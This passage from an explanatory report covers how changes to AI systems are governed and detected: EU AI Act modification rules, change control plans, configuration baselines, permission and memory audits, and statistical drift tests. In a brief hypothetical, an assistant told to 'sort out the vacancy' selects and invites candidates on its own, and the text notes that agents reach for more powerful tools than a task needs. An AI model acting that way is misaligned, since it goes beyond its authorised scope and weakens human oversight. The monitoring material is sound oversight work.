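| Retraining on the latest 12 months of applications | Retailer | Depends on the plan | Whether the results stay within tested limits |
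| Changing the scoring weights and lowering the shortlist cut-off | Retailer | Probably not | Whether the vendor tested those settings |
| Replacing the underlying general-purpose model | Vendor | Probably, unless planned | Whether the first assessment covered such a replacement |

Extending a recruitment tool from shop-floor jobs to all jobs probably changes the purpose that the vendor assessed. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use", and a test on shop-floor applicants is weak evidence of how well the tool ranks accountants. However, both uses count as recruitment, and Schnurr finds no clear threshold for extending a purpose within a single listed use.

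Retraining can change which groups a tool works well for without changing its overall accuracy. Suppose the tool correctly assesses 80% of 800 younger test applicants and 80% of 200 older ones. After retraining, it is right about 660 of the younger applicants (82.5%) and 140 of the older ones (70%), so its overall accuracy is still 80%. A plan that sets a limit only for overall accuracy would allow this update, so the limits should apply to each group.

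Changing the scoring weights can have a similar effect, even if the code and training data stay the same. For example, if the retailer gives more weight to unbroken employment, parents who took leave will move down the list. The vendor provides the settings, so it has foreseen that customers will change them, but it may not have tested every combination. The simplest solution is for the vendor to limit the settings to the range it has tested.

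If the vendor replaces the model, the change could affect every customer at once. If the change is substantial, the vendor has to do the new assessment, since it is still the provider. The retailer may notice only a different shortlist.

### Four hospital systems that depend on one another

Schnurr's second case has no obvious answer under the Act. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors to support surgery, and each has passed its own conformity assessment.

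- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before an operation.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic and is more cautious with patients whom System A rates as high-risk.
- System C monitors patients on the ward. It uses tighter alert thresholds for those at high risk and looser ones for those at low risk, to reduce false alarms.
- System D helps allocate beds and decide on discharges, partly from System C's estimates.

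The vendor of System A recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor planned this update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. However, Systems B and C may now receive scores outside the range on which their vendors validated them.

For example, suppose System A used to overestimate the risk for a healthy 80-year-old woman and put her in the high-risk class. The update correctly moves her to the low-risk class, so System C now alerts a nurse only after a larger change in her vital signs. When the vendor tested System C, patients like her were always in the high-risk class, so the vendor has no evidence that the looser thresholds are safe for them. System D may also suggest discharging her earlier, so the update may leave her less well protected even though it made her risk score more accurate.

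Article 72 covers part of this problem by requiring providers to monitor interactions with other AI systems where relevant. A recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu extends this to other devices and software. But the vendor of System C may not know that System A has changed. The hospital can see all four systems, but under Article 26 it monitors each one based on that system's instructions, which may not mention the others.

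Schnurr raises the question of how to divide responsibility but does not answer it. The hospital could reduce the risk by running the old and new versions of System A side by side for a few weeks. If many patients change class, the hospital should ask the vendor of System C whether the thresholds are still valid before switching. For this to work, System A's change plan would need to include advance notice to the hospital.

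### A general assistant without an assessed baseline

Whether a change is a substantial modification depends on how the changed system compares with its initial conformity assessment. A general-purpose assistant that is not high-risk has never had this assessment, so no document sets out which purpose the provider assessed or which changes it planned. There is therefore no baseline for judging a modification.

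Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that gives an AI system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if the system is technically unchanged. This rule works well when the company changes the purpose deliberately, for example by using a general-purpose system to build a tool that filters and ranks job applicants.

It works less well if the company gives all its employees the same general assistant. In Schnurr's example, HR staff rank candidates themselves but use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some also ask it to compare candidates' skills and experience. At a university, teachers use it to write exam questions and sample solutions, then grade the students' answers by hand. Schnurr considers it unclear whether either use is close enough to a listed purpose to turn the organisation into a provider. A low threshold would turn many organisations into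 providers, while a high one would exclude cases where a busy recruiter simply accepts the assistant's comparison.

The provider may then add tools, planning and more advanced reasoning. Suppose a manager asks the assistant to "sort out the vacancy in accounts", and it finds the applications, compares them and invites three people to interviews. It has selected candidates, which is a high-risk use, although nobody at the company decided to deploy it for recruitment. Schnurr notes that Article 25 is not well suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own actions, and asks for guidance on who would be responsible.

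The Commission's draft classification guidelines would help in some cases, because they generally hold the provider responsible for any high-risk uses it has not clearly excluded. But a provider that does exclude them could avoid both that responsibility and the duty to help a customer who becomes a provider.

A company can still record its own baseline when it starts using the assistant, and review that baseline before switching on anything new. For example, before giving the assistant access to email, someone would have to ask whether it could then contact job applicants.

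### Four layers of change

To make the rule easier to apply, Schnurr suggests that the Commission's guidelines sort changes by where they occur. He gives four layers:

| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Model | Training on different data, a new architecture, the ability to process images |
| System | New tools or data sources, a revised system prompt |
| Safeguards | Different input or output filters, new safety thresholds |
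| Organisation | Different human oversight, a transfer of control between provider and deployer |

A provider that looked only for new model versions would miss the other three. In the benefits office, adding memory and the power to send letters changes the system, and the 48-hour rule also changes how oversight is organised.

However, the organisational layer does not fit the legal definition of substantial modification well. Article 3(23) requires a change "to an AI system", and the Act defines an AI system as machine-based. If the office halves the time officers have for each file, it weakens a safeguard but does not change the machine. An authority might have to rely instead on the deployer's duties under Article 26, which would not require a new conformity assessment. The guidelines should specify whether a change in staffing or working time can count as a substantial modification.

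Schnurr also suggests lists of changes that do and do not count, similar to those in EU guidance on medical software. These lists would help engineers, who often make a change before a lawyer hears about it. The lists would need regular revision, because an entry such as "adding a search tool" can cover anything from a statute library to a live database of personal records.

Small updates can also add up to a large change, even when each is harmless. Suppose a provider treats an update as routine if it lowers no group's accuracy by more than one percentage point. Six updates that each lower the same group's accuracy by 0.8 points would all pass, but together they would lower it by 4.8 points. If the provider compared each update with the approved baseline instead of the previous version, the second update would exceed the limit, with a total loss of 1.6 points.

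Schnurr proposes that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether small updates have added up to a substantial change, though he warns that this would add to the compliance burden. The added burden should be modest for a provider that kept its original test set and can rerun the same tests, but it would be much greater for one that kept only the final scores.

### Change control plans for American medical devices

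The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a more formal method for planned changes to medical devices. In December 2022, Congress gave it explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans. The agency finalised its guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

A manufacturer submits the plan together with its application to market the device. The plan has three parts:

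- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make, and whether they will be the same on every device or vary between hospitals.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test each change and release the update. It includes the results that a change must achieve.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and considers how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination.

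Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol. A typical change might make image-analysis software compatible with another scanner of the same kind. If the updated software fails the agreed tests, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

Changes made under the plan must keep the device safe, effective and within its intended use. The FDA also expects the plan to contain a limited number of changes that are specific enough to test, so a manufacturer could not use it to cover whatever improvements it thinks of later. Changing the plan itself generally requires another application.

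Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, is an early example of a product with a predetermined change control plan for future modifications. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before Congress wrote such plans into law. The agency highlighted the manufacturer's use of the plan in its January 2021 action plan on AI software.

The main difference from the EU rule for most Annex III systems is that the FDA must accept a device manufacturer's plan before the manufacturer can use it, whereas the provider of a European benefits tool assesses its own plan. The FDA's method also takes more of the regulator's time for each product, which is easier to justify for software that reads heart scans than for every AI office assistant.

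A benefits office could ask its supplier for a similar plan. For version 2, the plan might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Description | Retrain the assistant after each change in benefits law |
| Protocol | Test it on 1,000 claims that experts have already decided. At least 95% of its recommendations must be right, and no group of applicants may score more than two points below the approved baseline |
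| Impact assessment | The assistant may apply a new rule to old claims. Test both kinds, and compare the results with all earlier versions |

The test set has to be large enough for its limits to be useful. If only 50 of the 1,000 claims came from disabled applicants, a single wrong recommendation would move that group's score by two points. The supplier would need several hundred claims from each group, and often more, to distinguish a real two-point decline from chance.

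This plan would not allow version 3, because sending decisions is not on the list. It would not let the supplier add memory either. Those changes would require a new approval decision, and the supplier could not present them as part of a routine update.

A plan is less useful for changes outside the supplier's control. The update to System A in the hospital could pass every test in its plan and still disrupt System C. So a good impact assessment would list the other systems that use the output, at least those the supplier can identify.

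### Approvals that expire

A change control plan depends on somebody recognising when a change falls outside it. If an approval expires on a fixed date, the organisation has to stop or seek renewal then, even if nobody has noticed a change.

Some AI approvals in the EU already expire. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, certificates from notified bodies last up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five years for AI in regulated products. Renewal requires a reassessment. If a system no longer meets the requirements, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem in time.

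Most Annex III systems never receive a certificate from a notified body, because their providers assess the systems themselves. The EU AI Act sets no expiry date for these self-assessments. A provider that assessed a benefits tool in 2027 could still rely on that assessment in 2037 if nobody had substantially modified the tool, although the monitoring duties would continue.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes giving each deployment its own machine-checkable certificate, which would cover the human role as well as the software.

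The deployment gets five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control, and auditability. By default, it must reach a minimum on all five, so excellent records cannot make up for a missing off-switch. For safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's margin of error must reach the minimum. The authority can approve the deployment, approve it with conditions such as a mandatory human veto, or refuse it.

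The proposal defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, yet requires that score to be above a minimum. Under this rule, a dangerous deployment with a risk score of 90 would pass where a safe one with a score of 10 would fail. The score for effects on third parties has the same problem. Both scores are presumably meant to measure safety, but the formula needs correcting because the system turns scores into permissions automatically.

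An approved deployment would get a digitally signed certificate stating its scope, conditions and expiry date. The certificate would also contain a hash, a short code calculated from the files the authority based its decision on. If someone later altered a test report, the code would no longer match, but the hash would not reveal a report that was already false when the authority received it.

The authority could suspend or revoke the certificate after a serious incident, a change in the law or evidence of drift. Insurers and buyers could check the certificate's current status without asking the supplier. For the benefits office, this would solve the problem of an approval that nobody has looked at for years. The authority would still need separate evidence that officers had stopped reading the files before it could act on that.

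In the EU, notified bodies would be the obvious candidates to issue these certificates, since they already issue and withdraw others, but they would need expertise in how particular offices work. A national regulator would have more authority over public bodies but would need more staff. Letting insurers decide would be riskier, because a wrongful refusal mainly harms the applicant and may never lead to an insurance claim.

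Reviews could take a lot of staff time because each deployment needs its own certificate. A supplier that sells the same eligibility tool to 300 offices currently makes one conformity assessment, but the authority would have to review all 300 deployments. If a country has 2,000 such deployments and each review takes five working days, annual renewal would take 10,000 working days a year, or about 50 full-time reviewers working 200 days each. Renewal every four years would require 12 or 13 reviewers. The offices would also have to prepare evidence for each review.

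Less frequent renewal saves money but leaves changes undiscovered for longer. If a change is equally likely at any time and nobody reports it, it goes undiscovered for an average of six months with annual reviews and two years with reviews every four years. With annual renewal, however, reviewers can become careless if nearly every application is the same as last year's. An authority could do one technical review for all offices that use the same software, then examine each office's permissions and human checks separately.

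Expiry makes most sense for systems such as version 3, where an unnoticed change can harm people before anyone reads the decision. For version 0, an annual check by the office itself should usually be enough. Any office with an expiring approval also needs a way to work without the system. If the certificate for version 3 lapses on a Friday and officers can't decide Monday's claims themselves, the authority will be under pressure to renew it whatever the review found.

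## How can a change in configuration be detected?

A configuration change is easy to detect once the approved configuration exists in a form that a program can compare with the live system. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write the approved baseline as structured data, with one field for each setting or component.
2. Fingerprint each component with a hash, which changes whenever the file changes.
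3. Collect the same fields from the live system, on a schedule and at every release, and compare them with the baseline.
4. Grade each difference by how much it could matter.
5. Send the material differences to whoever gave the approval, and let only that person or body change the baseline.

The restriction in step 5 is easy to overlook, but without it, the team that runs the system could clear any alert by editing the baseline to match the drift.

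Step 3 has to use data from the running system, not its documentation. Dutta and Moharir inserted 33 changes into the records of 13 open-source agents, such as new tools, longer memory and missing approval gates. Their comparison program identified all 33, which is unsurprising because it only had to compare structured files that contained the changes. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the method depends on accurate declarations. If an office copies its "live" fields from the supplier's manual, a daily comparison could keep finding no changes while the system changes.

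A hash doesn't show what changed. Correcting a comma in the system prompt and deleting the instruction to leave individual claims alone both produce a new hash, so the office also needs to keep the approved text for comparison.

### Bills of materials for AI

The usual format for such a record is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's components. The current general reference is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published with agencies from other countries on 29 July 2026. It calls for a hash of each component, the author's digital signature, and a new record for every version or update. If a value is missing, the author should state whether it is unknown or deliberately withheld. To detect drift, the office must also keep the record the approver saw, because the latest record describes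 only the latest release.

CISA's document adds no fields specific to AI. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidelines for AI-specific fields. They cover the record itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The working group considered a field for autonomy and recognised its relevance, but left it out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy through other rules. The guidelines also have no dedicated field for persistent memory or human approval. An office could therefore follow them in full and still miss most of the difference between versions 0 and 3 of the benefits assistant.

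CycloneDX is one of the two dominant file formats. Version 1.7 covers machine-learning models and is an official standard, set out in Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). The next version would be much more useful for agents. It will record which tools an agent may call, where it needs human approval, and what it has done, according to OWASP CycloneDX's *cyclonedx v2.0 coming soon*. The project planned to release it in autumn 2026 and expected Ecma's approval in December.

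The other format, SPDX, has had profiles for AI and datasets since version 3.0. SPDX (2026) released a first test version of 3.1 in January. The formal international standard is further behind. DIN's *Information technology*, a project page of the German standards institute, lists version 3.0 as a draft and version 2.2.1, from 2021, as the previous edition.

*AIGen* (Pepe, 2026) notes that there is still little software that fills in these records automatically. For now, an office that uses an agent will probably have to add its own fields for memory, autonomy and oversight to a standard record.

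### Comparing version 0 with version 3

The record for version 0 might contain the following values. The values for version 3 assume that it retains its memories for a year.

| Field | Version 0 | Version 3 | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| `purpose` | Find legal references | Decide benefit claims | New purpose |
| `model_version` | 4.1 | 4.1 | No difference |
| `model_hash` | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing to compare |
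| `prompt_hash` | 7c41 | e09b | New instructions |
| `tools` | Search law | Search law, read case files, draft letters, send decisions | More autonomy |
| `memory_retention` | None | 365 days | More memory |
| `memory_reach` | Same session | All cases | More memory |
| `if_no_response` | Nothing happens | Decision goes out after 48 hours | More autonomy, less oversight |
| `human_check` | Officer decides | Officer may object | Less oversight |
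| `users` | Benefits officers | Benefits officers | No difference |

The most informative line is `if_no_response`, because it shows whether the tool waits for an officer. If both model hashes are "unknown", a simple program would treat them as a match, when it should report that it could not check the model.

Some important changes would leave every line the same:

- Officers stop reading the cited law before they decide.
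- Each officer's workload rises from 40 decisions to 60.
- The memory fills up with remarks about applicants, within the approved retention period.
- Someone adds a folder of old decisions to the guidance library that the assistant already searches.
- Officers use version 0 to settle individual claims by typing in the applicant's circumstances.

The office can detect several of these changes by adding fields for decisions per officer, documents in the library and entries in memory. Finding out whether officers read carefully requires testing them, because no field can show it.

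### Grading the differences

A numerical risk score is a poor way to decide which differences are material. Dutta and Moharir scored their agents with two formulas that ranked them in a similar order (a correlation of 0.73), but the formulas agreed on an agent's risk label only 46% of the time. A short list of kinds of change is easier to apply consistently. For the benefits office, it could look like this:

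| Grade | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spelling correction in the system prompt | Keep a note |
| 2 | Another public database of laws | The system's owner reviews it within a week |
| 3 | Persistent memory, or a new group of users | The approver decides before the change goes live |
| 4 | Letters can go out without a response from an officer | Switch the function off and tell the approver |

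Whether a grade 3 or 4 change also needs a new conformity assessment is a separate legal question.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* sets out a requirement that fits the top grade. If a model's capabilities or autonomy exceed what the safeguards were designed for, the organisation must detect the mismatch and then either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the system to what the existing ones can cover. The paper derives this requirement for coding agents inside a generic AI company, but it applies equally to a benefits office.

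In version 3, officers don't have time to check all 40 decisions before they go out. The office could upgrade the safeguard by sending each officer no more than 36 per batch, which just fits into the 15 working hours available, and by counting only working time towards the deadline. Or it could restrict the system by switching off automatic sending, which would return it to version 2. Restricting the system should usually come first because it takes effect immediately, while hiring officers or changing the deadline takes time.

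### Permissions granted and permissions used

The `tools` line shows what the assistant may do, and the logs show what it actually does. Comparing them often reveals a large difference. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, which found that accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another analysis, which found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more permissions than they needed. These figures come from conventional software, but unused permissions are a bigger problem with agents because agents often choose a more powerful tool than the task requires.

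To make the comparison, the office lists the permissions the assistant has and those it used over, say, 90 days. Suppose the first list has 12 permissions and the second has 8, one of which is not on the first. That permission needs an immediate alert, because either the first list is wrong or the assistant gained access some other way. The five unused permissions are candidates for removal, but the office should first ask what they are for, since a permission to send the annual letters about benefit increases may go unused for eleven months of the year.

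A list of tools is too coarse for this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which to limit an agent:

- which tools it can see
- whether the current step needs the tool
- which record, recipient or amount it may use the tool on
- how much data the tool returns
- how much authority it can pass to another agent

The record should include each tool's limits, because these can change while the tool's name stays the same. For example, "read case files" might first cover the claims assigned to one officer and later cover the whole region.

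Permissions can also change without anyone editing the assistant. Some agents have their own accounts, while others act with the permissions of the person using them. If the benefits assistant works through officers' accounts, it gains access to fraud files when an officer is promoted to fraud investigator. The comparison should therefore include the permissions the assistant gets from its users.

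Even with a complete list, a reviewer who considers each permission separately can miss risks. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that cannot read sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. In the benefits office, reading medical reports and sending email may each be acceptable, but together they let the assistant send a medical report to the wrong person. The reviewer should ask what the assistant could do with all its permissions combined.

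*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends limiting permissions to the current task instead of attaching them permanently to the agent. The assistant would get access to one case file when an officer opened the claim and lose access when the officer closed it. It would need explicit reauthorisation for anything outside that scope. Fewer permissions would accumulate this way, but the office has to define tasks narrowly enough for the limits to restrict access.

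### An inventory of what the system has stored

Memory settings show how long the system may keep information, but not what it has kept. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) distinguishes facts that an agent saves in a dedicated memory from information it recalls from old conversations. An agent may save facts at a user's request or on its own initiative, and users can view some of them, but others may be hidden. An office that exports only the visible entries could miss the hidden ones and the old conversations, so it should ask the supplier about both.

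A useful inventory lists, for every entry:

- the person and case it concerns
- the conversation or document it came from
- whether a person or the system saved it
- the date it was saved and the date it expires
- any summaries or other entries based on it

The source matters because stored notes can distort what people said. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an agent's notes sometimes expressed a claim more confidently than the user had. For example, "the applicant may have a partner" could become "the applicant has a partner", and an inspector would need the original conversation to notice the change.

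According to the survey, sensitive content can also build up indefinitely if entries don't expire automatically and users can't delete them. Counting the stored entries can reveal this. For example, if the assistant saves 200 remarks a day and deletes each one after 30 days, the total should level off at about 6,000. If it reaches 20,000, deletion isn't working or the assistant is saving more than expected. Checking the age of the oldest entry is even simpler.

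*Always-On Agents* (2026) argues that without a record of how one memory entry led to another, nobody can reliably delete information or trace an action back to it. But a tamper-proof log of the memory may itself preserve what the applicant asked the office to delete, and the paper finds no settled solution. The office could reduce this conflict by logging each entry's number, date and source without its text.

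A deletion also needs more than one check. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) checks an agent's memory before a deletion, after it, and again after the agent next writes to memory. The last check is needed because the agent could save the deleted fact again from a conversation that still contains it.

A hash of a live memory is of little use, because every new entry changes the hash. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording a hash of the initial memory instead. That hash would show whether the system started with the approved contents, and the inventory would cover everything saved since.

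### Tracing a change through connected agents

A change to one agent can affect others whose own records stay the same. *Recursive Governance* therefore turns a bank's list of agents into a graph. Each node is an agent with its risk score, tier and current status. An edge from agent A to agent B means B uses A's output or calls A as a tool. A program builds the graph from configuration files that list each agent's model, tools, prompt hash and dependencies. It scans the files on a schedule and whenever someone saves a change to them.

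If an agent fails its validation test, the system blocks every agent downstream of it, however many steps away. It also calculates how seriously each agent is affected:

Rᶜ = R + 15F + 5B

R is the agent's own risk score, F is the number of failed agents upstream, and B is the number of blocked ones. Suppose one agent extracts income from payslips, a second uses the result to assess eligibility, and a third writes the letter. If the payslip agent fails, the eligibility agent gets 15 extra points for one failed agent upstream. The letter agent gets 20, because it also has a blocked agent upstream. The points help staff see the extent of the problem but don't decide which agents stop. If they did, a high-risk agent could be stopped permanently because of its own score.

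Four events trigger an alert or a change of status:

- The running prompt's hash differs from the registered one. The system suspends the agent until someone reviews the change.
- The provider reports a new model version. The agent stays suspended until it passes validation again, with no exceptions in Tiers 1 and 2.
- An agent upstream fails.
- The agent's written reasoning moves too far from approved examples, which is a test of behaviour and not of configuration.

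How quickly the system detects a new prompt depends on the tier. It compares the hashes at every use in Tier 1, daily in Tier 2 and weekly in Tier 3. Version 3 of the benefits assistant is in Tier 3, so at 40 decisions a day, an unauthorised prompt could affect 200 decisions in a working week before the next check. Comparing two hashes takes almost no computation, so there is little reason not to do it at every use for all agents.

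The paper tests the method on 17 simulated agents with 15 connections. When the trade execution agent fails, the system blocks the six agents downstream and leaves the other ten running. This confirms only that the program follows its rule, because the rule guarantees that result. The simulation uses artificial data and no language model. The reasoning monitor flags all seven failed or blocked agents and none of the others, but the researchers had added a large artificial drift to exactly those seven. The study can't show how often the system would stop a real bank's agents unnecessarily, or how many connections staff would forget to declare.

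The most serious practical problem is that the graph can miss connections. Two agents that share a memory can influence each other even if neither lists the other as a dependency. The rule also responds only to failures. In Schnurr's hospital example, nothing fails when the vendor updates System A, so the rule would block nothing, although the graph would still show that System C uses System A's scores. It would be sensible to also notify everyone downstream whenever an agent changes materially, even if it passes its tests.

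### When the vendor replaces the model

Some vendors change hosted models without telling customers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 endpoints, the online connections through which customers use a model, every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. Of these changes, 34 affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to be more stable. Two of the providers, when asked, declined to share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly.

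Resellers may supply a different model from the one they advertise. *AgentProv* (2026) cites a survey of 17 third-party services in which 45.8% of endpoints failed an identity check. Some services had replaced the model entirely, for example by supplying the much smaller GLM-4-9B as GPT-5.

The customer's record won't show that the provider has changed the model if the advertised name stays the same, and the customer can't calculate a hash without the model's files. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* suggests a signed statement from the provider that links a model to a specific version of the endpoint. The statement is only as reliable as the provider, but it gives the customer something specific to enforce. The contract should also fix the version, require notice of changes and let the customer keep the old version long enough to test the new one.

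The vendor's hidden instructions can change too. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or faulty updates altered the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on X. A customer's record would not include such instructions. The customer can check for changes independently by regularly sending the same test prompts and comparing the answers. The paper presents a method for doing this that costs about a thirtieth as much as alternatives.

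A confirmed replacement is at least a grade 3 change, even if the new model is better. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* points out that monitoring calibrated for the old model may not suit the new one, so a replacement could immediately create a gap in monitoring.

CISA notes that hosted software changes so often that a new record for each change could overwhelm both supplier and customer. An office could accept a weekly summary of routine updates, but the supplier should still give advance notice of changes to the model, memory, tools or approval settings.

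### When staff connect a tool themselves

Suppose an officer connects the assistant to a personal cloud drive to avoid uploading documents one by one. The comparison program will detect the drive as an extra entry if it retrieves the live system's full list of tools, but not if it only checks whether the approved tools are still present. It will also miss the drive if the connection runs through a browser extension.

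The office therefore has to look outside the assistant as well. Its login system may show which outside applications officers have authorised, and its network logs may show data going to an unfamiliar service. Blocking unregistered tools by default is safer, because the office may detect one only after case files have left. No technical check will catch an officer who copies the text by hand into another program.

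A tool can also change after it is approved. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a record for skills, which are add-ons that extend what an agent can do. The record would list each skill's version, content hash, declared permissions and dependencies in a CycloneDX-compatible format. The office could tell from a new hash that the developer had changed a skill, even if its name was the same.

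People usually connect tools because the approved system lacks something they need. If a request for a harmless read-only tool takes three months, many won't submit one. If the office decided within a few days, its records would be more accurate and officers would have less reason to bypass the request process.

### When small changes add up

Each of the following changes to version 0 could pass a normal review.

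| Month | Change | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|
| January | The assistant can read case files | Officers already have access |
| March | It keeps remarks for 30 days | Officers no longer have to retype them |
| May | It drafts letters | An officer still sends them |
| July | It sends a letter when an officer clicks "approve" | An officer still approves each one |
| September | It sends unanswered drafts after 48 hours | The office has a backlog |

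Comparing September's configuration with July's shows one changed line, but comparing it with the approved baseline shows three new tools, a memory and automatic sending. The person reviewing September's request should see the full difference from the baseline, because the whole resulting system needs approval.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* finds that the published controls for AI coding agents review individual changes but not their cumulative effect. It also explains that small changes may not cancel out, because they come from the same pressure to work faster with fewer alerts. Under that pressure, exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that never seem to catch anything, and review requirements stay the same while the volume of work grows, so several safeguards weaken at once. The analysis is based on public documents, so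 it can't establish how often this happens inside companies.

The paper recommends tracking the number and age of exceptions. An office that grants twelve exceptions in a quarter and closes two has ten more than before, even if each one was reasonable. Giving every exception an end date would stop the total from growing by default. If staff still need an exception after two renewals, it has become part of the normal configuration, and the approver should either add it to the baseline or end it.

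## How can drift be detected when the configuration has not changed?

The benefits assistant can start to answer differently while its configuration record stays the same, for example because its memory has filled up or a new law has brought in a different kind of applicant. To detect this, the office has to measure the cases the assistant receives and the answers it gives, and compare both with measurements taken at approval.

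### Comparing current cases with the baseline

Banks have a similar problem with credit scorecards, which estimate how likely a customer is to default. A bank may have to wait 12 months to learn whether an estimate was right. In the meantime, it can check whether its current customers still resemble those in the data behind the scorecard. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe the most widely used measure, the *population stability index* (PSI):

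PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

The bank first sorts customers into groups, for example by income. For each group j, qⱼ is its share of customers in the baseline and Pⱼ is its share now. A group adds nothing to the index if its share is unchanged, and a positive amount if it has risen or fallen.

The benefits office could sort its claims by the applicant's situation:

| Group | Baseline share | Share this month | Contribution to PSI |
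|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 70% | 55% | 0.036 |
| Self-employed | 10% | 25% | 0.137 |
| Pensioners | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| Students | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.174 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial one. The change here counts as small, although the self-employed share has more than doubled. How much the change matters depends on how well the assistant handles self-employed claims. If it is wrong on 12% of them and 3% of all others, its overall error rate rises from 3.9% to 5.25%, even though the assistant works as it did before.

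The rule of thumb also does not account for the number of claims. With ten equal groups and only 100 claims, the index would exceed 0.1 by chance more than a third of the time. With 10,000 claims and no real change, it would stay below 0.002 in about 95% of months, so a value of 0.05 would be strong evidence of a real shift even though it falls below the rule's 0.1 threshold.

The office can set a better threshold by simulation. It draws a random sample of the right size from the baseline shares, calculates the PSI, and repeats this thousands of times. Setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of the simulated values gives a false alarm rate of 5% per check. An office that checked 20 characteristics every month would still get about one false alarm a month.

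By contrast, a purely statistical threshold can flag changes too small to matter when there are many cases. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a bank whose share of male customers moves from 50% to 50.5% in a sample of 100,000. A standard test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, but few bankers would care about the difference. It therefore makes sense to require a change that is both statistically clear and large enough to matter. To judge whether a change is large enough, Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest measures that don't depend on sample size, such as the overlap between the two distributions. In the benefits example, the overlap is 85%.

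Small groups can also have a large effect on the PSI. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025), which turns the PSI into a formal test with known error rates, warns that a single group can dominate the index. For example, a group that grows from 0.1% to 5% of claims adds 0.19 by itself. If a group had no members in the baseline but has some now, the index becomes infinite.

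The office can calculate the same index for the assistant's outputs, such as the shares of claims it recommends approving, refusing or sending back for more information. The index can miss errors that cancel out. If the assistant wrongly refuses five more claims and wrongly approves five others, the shares stay the same.

### Watching for a small lasting shift

Suppose version 2 processes 100 claims a day and normally recommends refusing 20 of them. One day the number of refusals it recommends rises to 24 a day and stays there. The PSI for this change is only 0.009, so it would stay below the usual thresholds however long it lasted. A monthly comparison also discards the fact that the rate was slightly high the month before.

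The *cumulative sum test* (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small deviations over time. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect degradation in medical AI, recommends it for subtle, gradual changes. For the benefits office, the running total could be:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 20 − 2)

Here xₜ is the number of refusals on day t, 20 is the baseline, and 2 is an allowance for ordinary variation, set at half the shift the office wants to detect. The total tends to fall on a normal day but can't go below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't offset a later rise. The office investigates when the total reaches a chosen threshold, such as 20.

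The first ten days after the rise might look like this:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 25 | 21 | 27 | 24 | 19 | 26 | 27 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| Running total | 3 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 14 | 17 | 21 |

The alarm goes off on day 10, although no single day looks unusual. The daily count has a standard deviation of 4 in a stable period, so 27 refusals is well within the normal range.

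The threshold determines both how often the office investigates for nothing and how long a real change goes unnoticed. These approximate figures assume that claims are independent of one another and that the rate stays constant apart from the one rise:

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a rise to 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 90 working days | 6 working days |
| 16 | 250 working days | 8 working days |
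| 20 | 650 working days | 10 working days |

Each increase of 4 in the threshold multiplies the time between false alarms by more than two and a half but adds only two days to the detection delay. This pattern holds generally: *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that the time to a false alarm grows at least exponentially with the threshold, and *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) finds that the delay grows at most linearly. A moderately high threshold is therefore usually a good choice.

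For comparison, the office could investigate whenever a single day had more than 32 refusals. That rule would give false alarms about as rarely as a threshold of 20, but would take nearly 40 working days on average to detect the rise.

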